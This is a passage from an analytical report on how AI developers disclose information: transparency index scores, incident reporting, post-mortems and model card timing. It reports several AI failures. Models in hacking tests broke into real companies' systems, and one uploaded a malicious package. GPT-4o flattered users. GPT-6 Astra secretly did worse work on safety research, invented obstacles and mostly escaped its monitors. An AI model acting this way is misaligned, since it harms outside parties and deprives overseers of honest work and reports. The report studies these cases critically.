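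Meta missed the energy indicator because it gave the power of each chip in watts but no total. Multiplying its two published figures, 7.38 million chip-hours and 700 watts, gives 5,166 megawatt-hours. This is an estimate based on the chips' peak power, but the criterion accepts estimates, so Meta could have earned the point by publishing the total and explaining its method. The team largely kept its old approach to scoring computing power, so the new indicators are not the main cause of these zeros. They show that a low score can come from poor reporting as well as from secrecy.

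We don't know how much of the nine companies' average 6.1-point fall comes from the change in indicators, because nobody has published scores for the 2025 disclosures using the 2024 indicators. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that differences in indicators, companies, reporting methods and flagship models may all have contributed. New wording alone could plausibly explain the falls of 2 to 9 points at Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs. It is a much less convincing explanation for the falls of 14 points at OpenAI, 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral, because all the companies were scored on the same new indicators. Still, those indicators could have suited some companies better than others, so we need to look at the disclosures themselves.

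### What companies stopped disclosing

The nine unchanged indicators allow a stricter comparison because both the company and the question stay the same. Wan and colleagues used them to look for information that a company disclosed one year but not the next. They found several clear cases and described others on closely related subjects.

In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of the computers it had used for training, but in 2025 it didn't name a provider. Disclosing the provider was the easiest upstream point to earn, and 9 of the 13 companies earned it. OpenAI also disclosed less about how it enforces its usage policies. Its system card for GPT-4 had described human reviewers, automated classifiers and penalties ranging from warnings to bans. The system card for o3 included little more than a statement that the model can refuse to generate an image if the request may break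 the rules.

These losses are real, but OpenAI didn't become secretive about everything. In 2025 it still met three of the five indicators on usage policy. It was also one of only four companies that tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release, and one of three that disclosed how well their safeguards worked. A company that had grown wary of giving its critics material would probably have stopped publishing risk tests.

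Meta's losses are broader. Its technical report for Llama 2 listed three categories of content the model should avoid: criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and no comparable list elsewhere. It also stopped disclosing the instructions it gave to people who created training data, and the stages and objectives of training. In 2024 it reported using 16,000 Nvidia chips, but a year later it disclosed only the type of chip and not the number. Meta's score fell by 8 points upstream, 13 on the model and 8 downstream, so no single new indicator or badly worded answer can explain the change.

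Mistral's largest loss came partly from a change of product. In 2024 its flagship was Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download. In 2025 it was Medium 3, whose weights Mistral has not released. The company lost the point for open weights, along with all 15 of its upstream points, which had covered matters such as data and computing. A company can keep its weights closed and still describe how it built the model, as Writer does, so the loss also reflects a change in what Mistral chose to disclose.

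AI21 Labs made its model weights more open but disclosed less about training. Its 2024 flagship was available only as a service, while the 2025 one was free to download. In 2024 the company said it had trained Jurassic-2 on 1.2 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, but it gave no such figure for the model's successor. It also dropped its figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions, including a carbon estimate of 200 to 300 tonnes that it had first published during the Index's 2024 edition. The loss of disclosures that the Index had prompted only a year earlier suggests that some of the 2024 rise in scores never reflected a settled practice.

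Amazon's loss was smaller. It had promised customers notice and time to adapt when it replaced a model with a new version. In 2025 it replied that it did not publicly disclose its protocol for Nova model versions, though its cloud platform labels each model with its life-cycle stage.

All nine companies had new flagship models in 2025, and these losses are information they had published about an earlier model but not about its successor. The companies did not necessarily withdraw any old documents. The comparison is less exact than an unchanged indicator might suggest, because a company may regard the two models as quite different products or may still plan to publish the missing documents.

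Wan and colleagues chose these cases as examples of lost information, so they may not be representative. The paper does not report how many points the nine companies gained and lost in total on the nine indicators. Stanford HAI and its partners publish scores for individual indicators, so other researchers could count them. Until someone does, the examples show that several companies disclosed less on particular subjects, but not how much of the average fall this explains.

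Participation also fell, and this decline does not depend on the indicators. Bommasani and colleagues report that the share of invited companies that agreed to write a report dropped from 74% to 30%. Companies did become less willing to take part, but these rates exaggerate the change because the team sent more invitations in 2025, including to companies that had never taken part. Of the 23 companies it contacted that year, at least 11 had written reports the year before: the seven that did so again, plus Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft and Stability AI. So up to 64% of the former participants returned, and none of the other invited companies took part.

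### What companies began to disclose

IBM and Writer became more open in the same period, at least by this measure, though the same changes to the index apply to their scores. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, with gains of 12 points upstream, 6 on the model and 13 downstream. It satisfied all 34 upstream indicators, the area where most of its rivals disclose least. It also satisfied six indicators that no other company did. For example, it described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, allowed third parties such as auditors to access that data, and released the code needed to train the model.

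Like Mistral's fall, IBM's rise came partly from a change of product. The team scored IBM on a model available only as a service in 2024, and on one with open weights in 2025. Copying the format of the sample answers must have helped too, but it cannot explain a gain this large. IBM also answered in more detail. On risk testing, for instance, it gave the model's results for seven kinds of harm, including deception, discrimination and the leaking of personal information, instead of a link to a technical report.

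Writer's score rose from 56 to 72, and 11 of the 16 points it gained came from the downstream section, on how customers use its models. It disclosed that its flagship model had cost about $7 million to $8 million to build, mostly for computing. IBM was the only other company to publish such a figure. Writer and AI21 Labs both first disclosed their energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but of the two, only Writer still disclosed its energy use in 2025.

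Even companies whose scores fell disclosed some new information. Anthropic lost 5 points overall, but it led the large developers on usage data after publishing an analysis of a million conversations with Claude and a study of the economic tasks people use it for. Amazon acknowledged not publishing the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged this for 30, so readers at least know that those omissions are deliberate. In earlier years, companies had often left such answers blank.

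Disclosure about security against theft improved more clearly. Many American developers had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models' weights. According to an earlier study that Wan and colleagues cite, 11 of the 16 companies that made commitments to the administration had published nothing about this one by the end of 2024. In the 2025 edition, 8 of 13 companies described their protective measures, some for the first time because the team had asked. The indicator was new that year, so comparing a company's old and new answers doesn't show this gain, while a point lost to a merged or stricter indicator counts in full against the company's total.

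## What developers publish about their own failures

The Index scores don't show whether developers explain their failures. The Index's two indicators on incidents first appeared in 2025, and a developer can satisfy both without reporting an incident. Better evidence comes from a second rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and from the accounts developers have published after something went wrong.

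### Points for having a procedure

Indicator 80 covers security incidents, in which an outside attacker breaches or disrupts the service. Indicator 81 covers misuse, in which someone uses the model to do harm, for example by running a disinformation campaign. To earn either point, a developer must state how people can report an incident, how quickly it will respond, and whether and when it discloses the results. Under the criterion for security incidents, "every incident need not be reported publicly", so long as the developer has a policy on the matter, which in principle could be to disclose nothing.

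The table below gives the results for eight companies. The scores for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google come from Stanford CRFM's company reports. The others follow from the totals in Wan and colleagues, because a company with all seven points for monitoring after release must have earned both of these points, and one with none must have missed both.

| Developer | Security-incident procedure | Misuse-incident procedure | Monitoring after release (of 7 points) |
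|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Google | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among the other five companies, Writer earned 6 of the 7 monitoring points, AI21 Labs 5, Amazon 4, Mistral 3 and Meta 2 (converted from the published percentages). The average across all 13 was 43%. Wan and colleagues describe monitoring after release as a completely new group of indicators, so there are no earlier scores for comparison. xAI's 0% could mean that the company stopped disclosing this information or that it never did.

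OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all received passing scores on security incidents, but they made very different commitments. OpenAI's is the strongest. It stated that it posts any material incident on its status page and publishes a full analysis of the cause within five business days of recovery. As evidence for this deadline, it quoted a note about one incident, on 10 June 2025, which is weak support for a general rule.

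Anthropic got the point because it had stated its policy, though it promised much less. According to Stanford CRFM's report on the company, Anthropic acknowledges outside reports within three business days but otherwise commits only to respond "promptly", and it makes no commitment to disclose its own incidents. It argued that disclosure could damage its security by showing attackers its weak points and forcing its security managers to spend their time answering frantic customers.

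Google pointed to the page where outsiders can report security flaws. In its answer, published in Stanford CRFM's report on Google, the company said it receives about 200 such reports a week, that a minor one may take a couple of weeks in a busy period, and that it features reports online. But these are mostly weaknesses that researchers have found, and the indicator is about attacks that have affected the model.

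All three companies failed on misuse despite having published real cases, whereas a developer can pass on security without reporting an attack. OpenAI gave no answer on misuse, although an evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute lists seven OpenAI reports on malicious uses of its models, from February 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's entry cites its March 2025 report on malicious uses of Claude, but the scorers found no policy on when the company makes such reports public. Google named the forms for reporting abuse but gave no response time or rule about publication.

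Neither indicator applies when a model misbehaves without an attacker or malicious user. Wan and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. They note that no indicator covers models' effects on users' mental health, although OpenAI discloses significantly more on this subject than Anthropic does, in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card.

The user feedback indicator is the most relevant to failures like ChatGPT's flattery, since a public summary of complaints could show outsiders that users have noticed a fault. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all scored 0 on it. The first three collect feedback but don't publish a summary, and Stanford CRFM's report on Meta records no disclosure about feedback.

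### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies from A+ to F in six domains, including information sharing. The grades depend more on judgement than the Stanford team's yes-or-no scores do, and they cover how safely a company behaves as well as how much it discloses.

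In late 2025 the institute checked whether each company had published a framework for reporting serious incidents. Its evidence sheet records "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta and xAI. For the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, it cites national rules on reporting unlawful content to the authorities. Those rules are legal requirements, so they aren't evidence of the companies' own openness.

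OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could still earn points from the Stanford team because the two teams asked different questions. The Stanford indicator concerns attacks on the service, and a contact form with a response time largely satisfies it. The institute looked for a system for serious incidents of any kind, and it compared the companies with a European code of practice that calls for a timeline, the harm caused and an analysis of root causes. "No information found" doesn't prove that a company has no such system. OpenAI told the institute that it has formal plans for responding to AI safety incidents, with staff on call and thresholds for escalation, but these plans are internal, so the public cannot read them.

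Most of what the institute found was about misuse. Besides OpenAI's series, it lists two Anthropic reports from 2025 and one from Google on attempts to misuse Gemini. Meta reports every quarter on abuse of its social platforms, but the institute found no equivalent for its AI models. xAI says it aims to be publicly transparent about risk, but has not said whether it will publish reports on misuse or on its models' own misbehaviour.

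Developers also share some information privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The institute says the details of how they use the agreement are unclear. If it works as intended, rivals may learn of a failure that the public never hears about, and neither rating would reflect the disclosure.

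The grades have changed only a little. In 2024, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, Meta failed, and the other four companies received D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The table below adds later grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the July 2026 edition, which also gives the winter 2025 grades. In the bracketed scores, an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

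| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
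| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |

Four companies' grades fell between winter 2025 and summer 2026, and only Meta's rose. But from summer 2025 to summer 2026, six of the seven companies with scores in both editions improved, all except xAI. The average for all seven rose from 1.40 to 1.47 (calculated for this report). The institute changed its indicators between these editions too, so we can conclude almost nothing from a change this small.

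In 2026, each of the top three companies got its best grade in information sharing. Anthropic received a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B−, while the other six companies ranged from D+ to D−. The same three companies did much worse on their conduct. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A company can evidently publish a lot while loosening its promises, which is one reason not to use the overall grade as a measure of openness.

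### A checklist, and OpenAI's flattering update

We can judge each account by asking five questions. How long did the developer take to publish it? Does it give a cause? Does it include numbers that show how bad the failure was? Does it name a remedy specific enough to check later? Did anyone outside the company examine the findings? Any ordinary post-mortem should cover cause and remedy. The other three questions matter more here because the company is writing for people who cannot inspect its systems.

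OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. It published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April and a long post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. The full explanation came quickly, a week after the release, but OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent, since anyone who used ChatGPT could see the problem and users had spent the weekend sharing examples.

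OpenAI's second post explained the cause much better than its first. The first said vaguely that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second identified the new training signal based on users' ratings and explained how it had combined with other changes. It also described the company's poor judgement in launching the update despite its own testers' unease. OpenAI could have left this out, because no outsider would have known about the testers.

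The posts are much weaker on numbers. Neither reports how often the model flattered users before and after the update, or gives figures from the user trial that had persuaded the company to launch. Readers learn that the update was noticeably worse but not by how much, and they can't confirm that withdrawing it fixed the problem. Anthropic published this kind of figure when it explained its infrastructure bugs that September, disclosing that 16% of requests to one of its models were affected in the worst hour. Misdirected requests are easier to count than flattering answers, though, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it launched the update.

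OpenAI promised specific remedies: new tests, the power to block a launch over bad behaviour, an opt-in testing phase for users, and announcements of even subtle updates. Outsiders can check some of these promises, for instance by looking for sycophancy results in later system cards. The account fails on the last question because neither post cites any outside review of OpenAI's explanation, and everything we know about the rating signal and the testers' doubts comes from OpenAI.

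OpenAI later described the same events rather differently in its response to the Future of Life Institute's survey. It gave the withdrawal as an example of its ability to reverse a release quickly, and wrote that it had "successfully utilized" the mechanism in response to "our finding" that the update was too flattering. This is accurate but incomplete, and the question was about emergency response. But someone who read only the survey would think that OpenAI had caught the fault, when according to its post-mortem it had missed it.

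### Models that entered real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, three developers disclosed that their models, during tests of hacking ability, had got into the systems of real organisations outside the test. Because the failures were similar, differences between the disclosures are less likely to come from the failures themselves, although the incidents surely differed in seriousness.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that the instructions had described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. It also judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned, meaning at odds with how the developer wants them to act, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic also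 disclosed that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where it could have reached people with no connection to the test.

Anthropic's assessment is more candid about cause than OpenAI's post-mortem in one respect. It acknowledges a troubling tendency in models that Anthropic sells, whereas OpenAI mainly blamed its own training and launch decisions, which it could correct. The assessment also found that the models made no attempt to conceal what they had done. This finding is reassuring, but it would benefit most from an outside check because Anthropic was judging its own products. British government testers reported a separate incident that the assessment does not include, so the total for Claude models is higher than four.

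Meta and Google confirmed their cases too. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) appeared in August, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) in September. Confirmation spares the public an argument over whether the event took place. But on the checklist, it supplies at most the number of companies hacked, which was one for Meta and three for Google. It leaves out why a model ignored the limits of its test and what the developer will change. Of the three disclosures, only Anthropic's assessment clearly treats the model's conduct, as well as the intrusion, as something to explain.

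One company's disclosure may also have prompted the next. Meta's confirmation came after Anthropic's first disclosure, and Google's came later still. An admission may be easier for a company that would not be the first to make one, and each admission gives journalists a question to ask other companies. Companies may also have searched their own records after hearing what had happened elsewhere. The timing is consistent with all of these explanations, but it could also be a coincidence if several laboratories were running similar tests on similarly capable models.

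None of these incidents would clearly fall under the two Stanford indicators, because the developers' own tests triggered them, without an outside attack on the model or a malicious user. The July 2026 grades in the AI Safety Index do not reflect them because the institute had published that edition by 7 July, more than three weeks before Anthropic's first disclosure.

### A failure that outsiders would probably have missed

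OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, reports that the company's own staff had seen the model GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with some kinds of safety research. The model did not tell them that it was doing worse work.

OpenAI tested this with matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research into making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing, a relative drop of about 38% (6 ÷ 16, calculated for this report from rounded figures). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The sycophancy post-mortem lacked a measurement like this, with a comparison that lets readers judge the size of the fault.

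The report is less complete on the cause, and OpenAI admits that it did not find the exact one. The poorer work was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI also acknowledged that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. It disclosed that its own monitors had mostly missed the behaviour, which a company that wanted only to look competent would have had good reason to leave out.

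The report did not follow a public scandal, so this was not a prominent failure as defined here and cannot show how OpenAI behaves after one. It does show that the company will sometimes publish damaging findings without pressure from a visible fault in a product.

### Do developers choose which failures to explain?

Developers chose to publish all of these accounts. If they explain the failures that are easy to explain and keep quiet about the rest, the published accounts will make them look more candid than they are. Reading more post-mortems does not solve this, because the failures developers keep quiet about will still be missing.

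The share of failures that get any public account can matter far more than the quality of those accounts. As a rough calculation, suppose that published accounts satisfy four of the five items on the checklist on average. Richards and colleagues found official responses to only 5.8% of new incidents in the AI Incident Database. If every response were a full account of this quality, and incidents without a response scored zero, the average over all incidents would be 0.058 × 4 = 0.23 items out of five. This is far too pessimistic for the largest developers' best-known failures, since the database also covers many smaller incidents and many other kinds of organisation.

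The subjects developers write about also suggest that they are selective about which failures they disclose. The most regular incident disclosures in the institute's evidence sheet are reports on misuse, which describe how the developer detected other people's abuse of its product and banned their accounts. These reports are useful, and in them developers concede that people can use their products for harm. But a long series of them is poor evidence that a company will be equally open when it is at fault.

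Amazon disclosed a failure under pressure, publishing an account of an interruption to its cloud service after the Financial Times had reported on it and on the role of Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The account does reasonably well on the checklist. It covers misconfigured access controls and describes a remedy, mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. Amazon also contests the story, saying that such errors can occur with any developer tool, whether or not it uses AI, that the event did not have a big impact, and that the newspaper's claim of a second event is "entirely false".

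In the same account, Amazon says it has had an internal process for more than two decades to review incidents, whatever their effect on customers. Presumably, the company has written many post-mortems that the public has never seen, and published this account because a newspaper had already reported the incident. The account may still be accurate, but Amazon published it when it had a reason to correct the record, so we should expect it to stress the points in dispute.

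Outsiders and employees could fill some of the gaps, but companies limit what they can say. OpenAI's programme for reporting vulnerabilities requires researchers to keep the details confidential until the company authorises publication. This is common practice in computer security and gives the company time to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it, but it also gives the company some control over which flaws become public. Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who report vulnerabilities in good faith, but its policy excludes the testing of models and the content they produce, where many of the failures relevant to this report would appear. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found Meta's rules for whistleblowers reasonable but judged that the company had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

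One way to test the objection is to compare failures that outsiders already knew about with those that a developer revealed itself. If developers were candid by habit, they should explain both kinds similarly. Users could see ChatGPT's flattery, and OpenAI explained it in detail but without measurements. The press had already reported Amazon's interruption, and the company's explanation was mixed with a rebuttal. OpenAI discovered the covert underperformance itself, and its report on that has the best measurements of any of these accounts. But a company that chooses its subject has time to run experiments before it publishes, whereas one responding to a scandal has to use whatever data it has. The difference in quality may therefore reflect a lack of time more than a reluctance to disclose.

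Anthropic's test incidents are harder to interpret. The company disclosed them itself, but its models had entered other organisations' systems, and those organisations might have noticed and reported the incidents first. Disclosure was probably safer even for a company that cared only about its reputation. The same reasoning applies to Meta and Google, and may explain why all three companies acknowledged embarrassing failures.

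The covert underperformance report is therefore the best evidence against the extreme form of the objection, that developers explain only what they cannot hide. The report had obvious drawbacks for OpenAI, and outsiders would have struggled to discover the behaviour, since the company's own monitors had mostly missed it. It also had some benefits, since other laboratories can now look for the same problem, and researchers may think better of a company that publishes such a result. But we cannot infer from one report how many similar findings remain unpublished, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

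## Safety documents at model release

Developers can decide which failures to explain, but they have less choice about publishing model cards and system cards, because critics expect one with each major model and notice when it is missing. Cards also come out far more often than the Index. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 cards for Gemini models with dates between February and November 2026, whereas the Index team scores one Google model about once a year. Researchers can therefore compare a company's last card before a failure with its first card afterward, often only months later.

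### Existence, delay and contents

Checking whether a document exists is the simplest measurement, but it reveals little by itself. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as of 11 January 2026. It found that 498 had some kind of model card, but the quality varied widely. For large developers, it is more useful to check whether they published a document that reports safety tests.

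The second measurement is the number of days between the public's first access to a model and the first such document. Both dates can be misleading, because a developer may call the first public version a preview and say the real release is still to come, and the date on a card is often that of its latest revision. Google DeepMind's list gives 27 June 2025 for the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, 94 days after the model came out on 25 March, but the first version of the card appeared about three weeks after the model.

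The third measurement is what the document contains. The four items relevant to failures are risk tests and their results, the names of outside testers, faults the developer already knows about, and safeguards. Several of the comparisons below rely on page counts instead, which are a crude measure of content.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and three other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to publish a report on every major public release that went beyond the state of the art. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

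Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text of the commitment covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. Under a literal reading, a company with the second-best model did not have to publish a report on it. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to a company's own most advanced model to date.

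In May 2024, Google, xAI and other leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to disclose their models' capabilities and their risk assessments, and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in the testing. They could withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". xAI had not made the White House commitments, so the Seoul commitments are the standard for judging its conduct.

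Neither text set a deadline, so a company that publishes a report months after a release can argue that it technically kept its promise, although by then many people will have used the model without that information.

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. (Wan and colleagues wrote a different paper, though Klyman and Bommasani worked on both.) The average score was 53%. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models, and all but Apple reported inappropriate uses. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, but earned no points for reporting limitations and appropriate uses. These scores predate the best-known lapses, which came in 2025.

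### Releases from 2023 to 2026

The table covers some major releases. It probably overrepresents lapses, because journalists are more likely to write about a missing card than one published on time.

| Public release | Model | First safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI GPT-4 | Technical report with system card | None |
| July 2023 | Anthropic Claude 2 | Model card | None |
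| July 2023 | Meta Llama 2 | Technical report and model card | None |
| December 2023 | Google Gemini 1.0 | Technical report with model card | None |
| May 2024 | OpenAI GPT-4o | System card, August 2024 | 87 days |
| June 2024 | Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Addendum to an earlier card | None |
| February 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | System card | Weeks |
| February 2025 | xAI Grok 3 | None found by July 2025 | – |
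| 25 March 2025 | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six-page model card | About 3 weeks |
| April 2025 | Meta Llama 4 | Model card, no technical report | None |
| 14 April 2025 | OpenAI GPT-4.1 | No card | – |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | System card | None |
| May 2025 | Anthropic Claude 4 | System card | None |
| 9 July 2025 | xAI Grok 4 | Model card dated 20 August | 8 to 42 days |
| August 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5 | System card | None |
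| November 2025 | xAI Grok 4.1 | Model card dated 17 November | None |
| November 2025 | Google Gemini 3 Pro | Model card and risk report | None |
| 2026 | Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | System card | Not clear |
| By July 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 | System card | Not clear |
| 9 July 2026 | xAI Grok 4.5 | None at launch | – |
| By October 2026 | Google Gemini 4 Argon | Model card dated 13 October | Not clear |

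Five of the eight releases from February to July 2025 had late or missing safety documents. This may not be a general decline, because OpenAI had already taken almost three months to publish a system card for GPT-4o in 2024, and o3 and Claude 4 had their documents on time. Of the five developers, only Anthropic has several releases in the table and no known lapse.

The secrecy hypothesis applies only to lapses that follow a public failure. OpenAI's lapses over GPT-4o, Deep Research (a tool that searches the web and writes reports) and GPT-4.1 all came before the update of 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter users, so that failure cannot have caused them. Similarly, xAI published no card for Grok 3, which came out months before the company's chatbot made antisemitic posts in July 2025. OpenAI's next flagship model after the ChatGPT update, GPT-5, had a system card at release.

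### The reasons companies gave

Google gave several reasons for the delay in publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card. All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports* recounts an interview in which Google's Tulsee Doshi said there was no card because the release was "experimental". On 2 April, a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". When the card came out two weeks later, Google was calling the model a "preview". According to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), the company promised a fuller report with the final version and said it would publish such reports "once per model family". Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments.

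The experimental label has some justification, since a developer may still be changing the model and test results can go out of date within weeks. But Google was advertising the model as its most capable and had offered it widely to American college students, who faced the same risks whatever the release was called. The policy also allows a model to be released to the public and withdrawn without ever having a card. Google DeepMind lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and explains in a footnote that it released that model only as an experiment.

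Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested two explanations for the late and thin card. Google might not have finished its safety tests, which would be a failure of safety, or it might have finished them and decided to withhold the results until the full release, which would be a failure of openness. A reader of the card could not tell which had happened.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. PauseAI's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025) says that the model card contained no substantive detail about external evaluations and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether government agencies took part. Google later named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said it had given the British government's AI Security Institute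 access only after the release, according to a passage from TIME quoted in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*.

The letter also asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, which would have closed the gap in the text. Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

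Google handled its next major release differently. In its *Progress Report* (2026), Google states that it published a risk report with the launch of Gemini 3, gave the AI Security Institute early access, and obtained assessments from the same three outside testers. The change came after the criticism and may have been a response to it, but new disclosure laws could have had the same effect. Because the criticism was about secrecy rather than a product failure, the case suggests at most that Google responds to complaints about missing documents.

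OpenAI said it published no safety document for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model" (TechCrunch, quoted in AllSides 2025). The company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. This is a fair reading of the White House text, which covered only models beyond the frontier. But OpenAI was also telling customers that GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's safety tests had put GPT-4o below the level at which it would withhold a model, and Kahn and Nolan point out that nobody outside the company could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

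Some results for GPT-4.1 became public later. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that the model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which was worse than o3 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It scored a much better 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people. Both figures would have helped a business choosing a model in April.

xAI gave no reason at all. It didn't answer questions about whether a card for Grok 4 existed, Nolan (2025) writes in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. A year later xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 without a card. Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5* contrasts this with OpenAI's detailed card for GPT-5.6.

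Meta did publish a card for Llama 4, so it had no absence to explain. Critics complained about how little it contained.

### Longer cards, and what fills them

Leading developers' cards have grown much longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts six pages of assessment for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and more than 200 pages in the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The later card covers honesty, evasion and deployment risks, and includes a psychologist's analysis of the model. Part of this growth comes from changes in the models. A system that can act for hours on a user's computer can go wrong in more ways than one that answers questions, so a card could double in length without its developer becoming more open.

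The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared several developers' safety documents. The middle column below shows the number of pages on severe risks, such as help with weapons or hacking.

| Document | Total pages | Severe-risk tests | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (two models) | 122 | 36 | 2 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | 0.5 |
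| Llama 4 | 14.5 | 1 | None listed |
| Grok 3 | No card found | – | – |

OpenAI's card was about a quarter as long as Anthropic's but had more than twice as many pages on outside evaluations. Google's had grown from six pages in April to 17. Llama 4's was nearly as long as Google's, but severe risks took up only 7% of it (1 of 14.5 pages, calculated for this report), compared with 47% of Google's. Meta said experts had tested whether the model could help with biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but it reported no figures, so the card satisfies the first two measurements and largely fails the third.

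*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed five leading developers' cards by hand, then used AI models to score the public documentation of 50 models. Three AI models judged whether the information on each subject was detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority decided. Subjects carried different weights, adding up to 100 points. Developers lost the most points on deception (148 across all the models), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116), all subjects on which failures embarrass chatbot companies. Each of these three subjects was worth 4 points per model, or 200 in all, so developers lost 74%, 62% and 58% of the available points (calculated for this report).

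That study covers a single point in time. The best evidence of change over time comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which examined the documents that accompanied 186 model releases from 2018 to 2025. It scored each release on seven subjects, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for one that readers could properly understand. The subjects included bias, privacy, environmental impact and sensitive content such as hate speech, but not weapons or hacking. Industry's release documents averaged 0.56, while evaluations by third parties averaged 2.64.

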